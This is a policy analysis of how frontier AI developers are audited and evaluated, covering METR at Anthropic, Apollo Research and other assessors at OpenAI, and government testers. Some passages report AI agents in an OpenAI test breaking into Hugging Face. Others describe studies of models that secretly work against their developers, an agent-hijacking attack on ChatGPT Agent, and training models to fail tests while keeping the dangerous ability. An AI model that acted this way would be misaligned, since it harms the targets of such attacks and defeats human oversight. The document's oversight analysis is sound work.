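| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same duties as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The department | The department and the attorney general |
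| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Compliance with the framework and related duties | Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 | Designation criteria due by May 2027 | Risks of an AI system | Verification organization, if a company chooses to hire one | The company | The agency can remove the organization's designation |
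| California's AB 1405 | Register due by December 2027; compulsory for auditors from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor | Usually the company | The agency can remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Compliance and systemic risks | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
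| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls | External auditor | Presumably the company | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Compliance and adequacy | Outside reviewer | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

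## Outside evaluators and government testers at AI companies

Illinois will not require outside audits of frontier developers until 2028. In the meantime, most outsiders who examine these companies do so because the companies agreed to it. Those agreements determine which records the evaluators see, which employees they can question and how much they can publish.

Most evaluators test models, for example by giving a model a set of hacking problems and counting how many it solves. Such a test can't show whether the company kept the promises in its safety framework, so a compliance check also needs the company's records and statements from its employees.

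### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has spent years testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR was one of the outside organisations that investigated the break-in.

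METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. METR's staff had only days on site, so they relied on AI to read the records, using free computing credits from OpenAI.

An AI can read the whole record, but it may miss something a person would notice, so people have to check its work. Suppose they read 300 random items that the AI had judged unimportant and found nothing of interest. They could be about 95 per cent confident that the AI had misjudged fewer than 1 in 100. Among 70,000 items, there could still be several hundred misjudged ones, and one of those items could explain why the attack began. If the AI came from the company under review, it might also share blind spots with the agents it was reading about.

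The review was closest to an accident investigation. Accident investigators may find that the company broke its safety plan, but they start from the damage and work backwards, so they have little reason to look at promises unrelated to the accident.

### Who pays METR

METR takes no money from AI companies. Individuals, foundations and public bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, fund its work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering.

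This removes the fee that kept auditors quiet in Gujarat, but METR still depends on the companies for access to their models. No law obliges a developer to invite METR back, and an evaluator of frontier models can do little without that access. A METR staff member has testified about a soft pressure to stay on good terms with the companies. In the auditor's truth-telling condition (b × L > F), future access replaces future fees in F.

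Despite this pressure, METR has publicly criticised a company it depends on for access. In November 2026, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, METR reported that the company's August risk report had understated how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. This doesn't show whether METR softened anything else.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

That finding came from a study of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. At 40 hours a week per person, that is roughly 1,100 hours,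 slightly less than the NRC now plans to spend each year on baseline inspection of a site with two reactors. Unlike the NRC's inspectors, who follow established procedures, METR had to work out how to measure something that nobody outside a frontier developer had measured before.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

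The study depended on inside access because its evidence included Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is hard to see without those models, and that someone looking only at public ones could have concluded that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

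A speed estimate measures the company's progress, and it becomes part of a compliance check when the company's plan contains a threshold for speed. Anthropic's framework has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had written about that threshold in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

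METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

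The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. The result also depends on whether the threshold counts all progress or only the part caused by AI. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Two honest checkers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of 2. A plan could avoid much of this disagreement by naming the indicator in advance and requiring the company to act when the upper end of the estimate reaches the threshold.

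Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, was less cautious than the review. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing, after reading their findings and Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

Of these evaluators, METR came closest to checking a company against its plan. Its review covered only whether Anthropic had reached a threshold. A full compliance check would also determine whether Anthropic had then put in place whatever the framework required.

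METR (2026) had also used non-public material to review the same section of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It then published an updated version of that review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside review can therefore correct a company's account of itself even when the reviewer cannot order a correction. But in another early review, METR had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

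### Most of the evidence stayed secret

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

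Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the acceleration could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

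The second reason deserves some weight, because a recipe for faster AI research is more dangerous to publish than a valve's test record. But it explains only why the public can't see the evidence. A second checker bound to secrecy could still see it. Without one, nobody can check METR's work the way the engineering colleges checked the auditors' work in Gujarat. Such a check is especially important here because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

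### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

McCandlish described the eleven-week study as separate from Anthropic's programme to embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised the programme on 12 September in an essay that called on the industry to slow down. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

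The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. It encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR keeps the team's work from any of its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

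Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms would allow a compliance check. An evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to the people who ran a safety test can find out whether the test happened before the release, and can publish the answer. METR decides whether to use its access this way, because the terms don't require it to check each promise in the framework.

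The terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. Two anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

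The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A company employee watching would discourage others from speaking freely. The ban would protect trade secrets but keep evaluators from using what they learn at one company to find faults at another.

Other evaluators get less from Anthropic than METR does. The company is developing three tiers of access:

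- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
- The third tier adds access like an employee's. METR is in it.

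Anthropic defends its approval rights over new evaluators as a way to build a working relationship while the evaluators learn how its models operate. An evaluator therefore has to satisfy the company before it can publish freely, which is an awkward way to select independent critics.

One of Anthropic's choices also seems to conflict with its own criteria. Clubic reports that the company wants evaluators that own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it named as an evaluator Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Faculty's staff may do careful work, but Accenture has a large commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

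### Are six people enough?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents.

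Six full-time people would work around 10,000 hours a year, several times the hours in the NRC's baseline inspection of a two-reactor site. That could be plenty for checking a list of specific promises. If a framework contains 100 verifiable promises and each takes two people a week to check, the work would take 200 person-weeks, and six people have roughly 270 a year after holidays. But they would have little time left to design their own tests, and a company that releases several models a year may need some promises checked several times. Krell's objection is stronger if the same six people must also search for unknown dangers.

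A bank examiner also works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas the METR team can publish a criticism, after which Anthropic decides what to do.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase, which it also presented as part of its White House Accord commitments.

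Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their users, has the most detailed published terms. It will send six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred when OpenAI used the models internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code and data, and training records that show the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can also question versions of a model saved during training.

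| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | In place by 15 October 2026 | Four months |
| Systems opened | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams can use | Code, data, training records and model versions relevant to the agreed claims |
| Kept closed | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can also withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
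| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two reports; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof before using what employees told it |

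METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI, again without pay. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can read the company's monitoring records to find failures that its tests missed. The other assessment covers the company's monitoring.

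Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI fix problems. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the extra help and notes a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

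All four will mostly study models and the tools for monitoring them. Apollo's third claim, about behaviour during internal use, comes closest to a check on the company, because it concerns what happened at OpenAI rather than what a model does in a test. Transluce and METR will judge whether some of OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, which is part of an adequacy check. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI kept to its safety framework.

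### The September pledge

Altman had said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

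OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

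Each side has a point about a different kind of check. For testing whether a model hides its intentions, saved versions of the model and records of its reasoning are probably more useful than access to Slack. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, outside testers until recently usually arrived at the end of training, shortly before release. They could therefore miss misbehaviour that started earlier.

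Free conversation matters more for finding out whether the company follows its own rules. An outsider who read only Boeing's approved documents would not have found its designees' warnings about the 737 MAX. An AI company might record that a safety test took place while its engineers complained to one another that a deadline had cut it short. An outsider who had no access to Slack and could speak only to approved contacts would have trouble finding that out.

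The rule on employees' statements adds to the difficulty. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the test ended early. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, which is a useful protection. But by asking, Apollo reveals that somebody talked, and if it was allowed to meet only a few people, OpenAI may be able to work out who.

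The November terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo called the pilot a first step towards broader access, and TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires access to everything an employee can see, including records that a developer might prefer to hide. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors. He also noted that its announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and he read the omission as a retreat.

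### The dismissals at OpenAI

Doubts about the programme grew after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The dispute over the dismissals concerns information given to outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. When the November terms appeared, Korbak wrote that "employee-like access" had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

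A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what confidential information leaves it. If an employee gives an evaluator secrets that the evaluator's agreement does not cover, the company can fairly treat this as misconduct, even if the employee meant well. But if the employee only answered the evaluator's questions, dismissing them punishes the candour that the evaluation depends on. Deciding which account is right would require knowing exactly what the researchers shared and what permission they had.

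Other employees can become more careful without knowing who was right. Like the miners at Upper Big Branch, an engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may decide to say nothing. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may not cover someone who confides in a private assessor. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written rule on what employees may tell an assessor would also help, because neither side could then claim to have misunderstood.

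### The British and American government testers

Governments also have their own testers. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI. Both have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Their work has included trying to get past the safeguards that stop models from helping with biological weapons, and testing products for security flaws.

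The American centre's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, shows what skilled government testers can do. OpenAI gave the centre's staff early access so they could learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

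These tests examined a product, whereas an inspector checking compliance would have asked whether OpenAI had done the security testing it promised before release, and whether anyone there had seen the flaws and allowed the release anyway. The centre's staff could have judged the answers, because they had the technical skill that the FAA office overseeing Boeing often lacked.

The testers' legal position is weak. A coal company can't turn an MSHA inspector away, but an AI company can decline a voluntary test, delay it or offer only some of its models. The British institute belongs to a government, but it is in the same position as the American centre: it can ask OpenAI for access but has no power under the agreement to punish a refusal. Relying on goodwill may also create the soft pressure that METR's staff member described, because a tester who embarrasses a company may find it harder to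 get access to the next model.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that testers can only request, including internal messages that its embedded assessors never saw, but it usually starts after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

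The American centre may also face political pressure. News reports in November 2026 described its staff as answering informally to the White House, which has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. An informal line of command leaves few records, so outsiders would struggle to find out if an official asked the centre to delay a test or soften a result, just as the public could not judge why NRC managers stopped the tests of electrical explosions in 2019. The reports do not show that anyone changed a finding. An administration also needs some way to direct its agencies, and close contact could help testers get a hearing when they find something alarming. Still, the centre's independence would be easier to defend if a law set out whom it answers to.

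A government tester does not need permission to use a product as any customer would. GAO, for example, has tested chatbots covertly, so the companies could not prepare. This works only for models that the public can use. The models that companies keep for their own research are often more powerful, and testers still need permission to examine them.

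## Dividing AI checks between government and private auditors

A law could give testers the right to examine the models that AI companies keep for their own use. Its drafters would have to decide which checks government staff should make and which could be left to private auditors. The main proposals use both, but differ on who should choose the auditors and how much the government should do itself.

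### A pattern from nine regimes

Stein and colleagues based their advice on AI on a comparison of nine auditing regimes. Eight were American, covering areas such as airliners, credit ratings and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and the ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. Public bodies were more involved where a few companies dominated the industry, and where potential harm, uncertainty, secrecy and the cost of checking were greater.

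The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For AI, they assumed two developers with 25 per cent each and four with 12.5 per cent each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. Their figure for nuclear power was 1,500. An industry with few companies needs fewer audits, so a public body is more likely to be able to do them itself.

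They turned this pattern into a three-step method. The regulator first asks how critical an audit is, which depends on the harm, uncertainty, secrecy and cost. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one. For less critical audits, the regulator then asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them cheaply. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits. An auditor hired by the company is suitable only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.

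For AI, this means public bodies would run the tests that examine a model's internals or try hard to draw out dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Private auditors under public supervision would run standard question-and-answer tests and check a company's security and governance. Most of a compliance check would count as governance, because it covers things like risk thresholds and emergency procedures.

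Stein and colleagues would leave governance checks to private auditors, partly because the evidence would do the public little harm if it leaked. METR's work at Anthropic weakens that reason. To judge how close the company was to one of its own thresholds, METR needed evidence that Anthropic considered too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

The researchers did not measure whether the regimes worked, so they had to assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Aviation has one of the most government-run regimes of the nine, but the FAA still approved the 737 MAX.

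### Private auditors with public backing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives private auditors a larger role. It argues that companies should not check themselves and that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, safety decisions and internal use of models. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit is modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

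The paper also proposes four levels of assurance that show how much an auditor took on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusions. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies, because levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

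The levels would make audit reports easier to compare. A certifier working at the equivalent of level 1 would probably have accepted PIP's account of its silicone, but a reader who saw the level would have known that fraud was still possible. However, a level only describes what an auditor could find, and an auditor with excellent access can still leave a finding out of the report. To discourage this, the paper recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It doesn't settle who should pay auditors, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company.

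Some of the paper's contributors would benefit from the demand for audits that it is meant to create. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded a nonprofit institute that promotes these audits. Other contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The contributors' doubts about whether government has enough staff are better founded than their doubts about its skill, since the American government's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed.

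Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, objects that the paper treats two different jobs as one. Producing a fact, for example by trying to break into a company's computers, takes different skills from weighing all the evidence about a risk. He sees little reason for the same organisation to do both. He also thinks the company should report most of the facts and outsiders should produce only a small share.

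An assessor who mostly reads company evidence would save a lot of specialist time but would depend on the company's records. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine, the company recorded some hazards only in books that inspectors did not normally see. The assessor should therefore have someone else reproduce a random sample of the evidence.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market of private regulators in 2023. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises their idea and a similar one from the nonprofit Fathom. In both, the government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies to make sure developers achieve them. A body that fails could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulators impose real penalties on developers. Fathom's version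 leaves these out and offers developers who join some protection from lawsuits.

Supporters expect competition to improve the tests. A private body that invents a better test for a dangerous ability could use it without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* says such a market should reward rigour and continuous improvement.

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies that the private bodies would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government approval. If an agency would not give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The penalties came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival. He adds that customers may not demand strict checks. People buying a building want a strict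 fire code because they could lose the building, but much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on people who never bought the product.

Evidence from New York's emissions-testing garages supports him, because the garages became more lenient where they had more competitors. The small number of AI developers is another problem. Suppose every client pays an auditor the same fee, and the auditor loses a client if it honestly reports that client's breach but loses all its clients if a back-check exposes a false report. The auditor then does better by telling the truth only if the chance of a back-check is greater than 1 divided by the number of clients. For an auditor with 50 clients, a chance above 2 per cent is enough. For one with three AI developers as clients, the regulator has to back-check more than a third of its clean reports.

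The regulator also has to be willing to revoke an auditor's licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Few firms understand frontier models, so a regulator would be under the same pressure to keep a bad auditor.

Scholl thinks random assignment would solve the problem of lenient auditors, but he goes too far in claiming it would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A regulator can assign auditors and still give more work to those whose findings the back-checks confirm, much as the Gujarat experiment paid accurate auditors more. He is right about entirely new tests, though, because nobody can back-check a result that only one auditor knows how to measure. The government would probably have to pay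 for research on new tests separately.

### California's November report

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His administration's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 16 November 2026, goes further than the bill by proposing compulsory state standards and compulsory independent verification. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

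Under California's proposals, licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois officials, by contrast, will receive only a redacted audit report. California's verification would cover training and development as well as public use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), so a company could not avoid it by using a model only internally.

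The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. However, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts asked the state only to consider having officials assign the verifiers. Assignment matters more here than in most auditing schemes because California's verifiers would write their own testing procedures, whereas Gujarat's auditors all measured pollution against the same legal limits. A developer that could choose its verifier could therefore look for one with an easy test, as well as one that would apply it leniently. If the legislature decides against assignment, the state should at least approve each procedure before anyone uses it.

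The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. So California would still need other funding for staff who can understand and back-check the unredacted findings.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 doesn't assign routine verification to any official, so California has so far relied mostly on trust. The November proposals would change that, but they need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which the legislature could pass without changing who audits the developers.

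### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from AI developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each of them. Assignment is key to the plan, which closely resembles the reformed system in Gujarat, with its central pool of money and assigned auditors.

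The federation prefers private auditors to agency inspectors because it expects federal agencies to become less independent. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited agencies' expertise and independence, and that partisan influence on agencies is growing. Private auditors would help to some extent, since an official can't quietly cancel a test that an outside firm has already run and reported. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse directly, so officials could still steer friendly auditors towards favoured companies unless the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random.

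The voluntary fee is a more serious weakness. If a developer can stop paying after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse has the same reason to please developers that a private auditor has. The clearinghouse would have even more to lose, because one large developer might provide a quarter of its income. A compulsory fee like the NRC's would remove this threat.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a similar industry fund. An independent manager would run it, which would reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. To qualify for the money, assessors would need good security and a record of finding flaws by attacking AI systems.

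### Annual audits of short-lived models

An annual audit suits a gas platform better than an AI developer that replaces its models every few months. Suppose a developer releases a model every quarter and skips a promised test before the January release. The auditor reviews the whole year and reports at the end of the following February, and the developer publishes a summary a month later. By then, the untested model has been out of date for almost a year.

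Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture at regular intervals and return whenever the company released a model or had a serious incident.

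More frequent checks need more people. In the earlier example of a framework with 100 promises, checking each one once a year took 200 person-weeks. Suppose 30 of the promises apply to every release and the developer releases four models a year. Checking those 30 for each release takes 240 person-weeks, and checking the other 70 once takes 140. The total is 380 person-weeks, nearly twice the original 200 and more than a team of six could do in a year.

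Checking only at release would also be too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an OpenAI test at the time. Checks on promises about testing and containment should begin before the company runs a new model with access to other computers.

### How many specialists

Stein and colleagues estimated that the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They scaled the number of staff who do this work in other industries to the AI industry's American revenue, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This gave estimates of 600 to 900 staff based on aviation's 1,800, 100 to 200 based on medical devices' 1,200, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the 40 who work on nuclear cybersecurity.

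The range is so wide because revenue is a poor guide to the amount of work, as the researchers acknowledged. If six developers tripled their sales, the estimate would triple, but there would still be only six developers to audit.

Counting the work directly gives a lower figure. Stein and colleagues thought gathering evidence about a single threat from a model could take up to a dozen people. If 12 people spend two weeks on each of four threats, each model takes 96 person-weeks. Six developers each releasing four models a year would require about 2,300 person-weeks. Checking compliance at 380 person-weeks per developer would take about another 2,300. If each specialist works 45 weeks a year, the two jobs need about 51 people each, or 102 in total. That leaves out managers, trainees and lawyers, so the researchers' "hundreds" may be somewhat high but is not absurd.

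If private auditors did all the compliance checks and the government repeated a third of them, the government would need 68 specialists instead of 102, plus time to read the auditors' reports, but the country as a whole would need 119. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) reports that respondents to a US government consultation were already warning of a shortage of qualified evaluators. As with chemical site inspections, private auditors would relieve that shortage only if they attracted people who would not work for the government.

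Governments can also make the available specialists more productive. According to Fortune, the EU's code of practice says developers of models with systemic risks should let external evaluators test those models free of charge. This leaves a small evaluator more money for staff.

### Evidence the public can't see

A private auditor can read a company's secrets and publish only a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as a criticism. This arrangement protects commercial secrets, but readers have to trust both the auditor's judgement and its honesty. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to the company's board and executives, and only in some cases to regulators. California's proposal to give regulators the unredacted findings every time is better for back-checks, because a second checker can then start from the same evidence. The state would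 have to guard those findings carefully, since an attacker could use a list of a company's security weaknesses.

A company may also withhold information from an auditor. If the auditor makes a best guess about what is missing, a company with unusually bad results does better by hiding them. Treating missing information as a failure removes this advantage but can make the rating less believable. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, and that some staff at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously.

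A regulator with a legal right to the evidence can do better by recording that the company has not shown it kept the promise, and setting a deadline for showing it. The company can easily correct the record if it kept the promise, and gains only a few days by hiding the evidence if it didn't.

### One clause, four tasks

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to testing every new model's ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If a model scores 50 per cent or more, the developer may release it only with a filter that blocks at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The table shows one way to divide the compliance checks.

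| Task | Company | Private auditor assigned by the regulator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | Proposes a test that suits its model | Advises on the method | Approves the test and both thresholds |
| Gathering evidence | Runs the test and keeps the records | Examines records, questions staff and repeats part of the test | Runs the parts that need secret knowledge of weapons; back-checks a third of releases |
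| Judging the evidence | Explains any departure from the clause | Reports whether the company followed the clause | Decides close cases and whether the clause is still adequate |
| Enforcing | Corrects the fault | No role | Orders, fines and withdrawal of the model |

The government is better placed to set the test. Its weapons experts know things they can't share with a company or most auditors, and it loses no sales if the threshold is 30 per cent instead of 50. The company knows its model best, so it should still propose the test, as an offshore operator proposes how often to test a valve. The government should keep some of the questions secret, because a company that knew them all could train the model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability intact.

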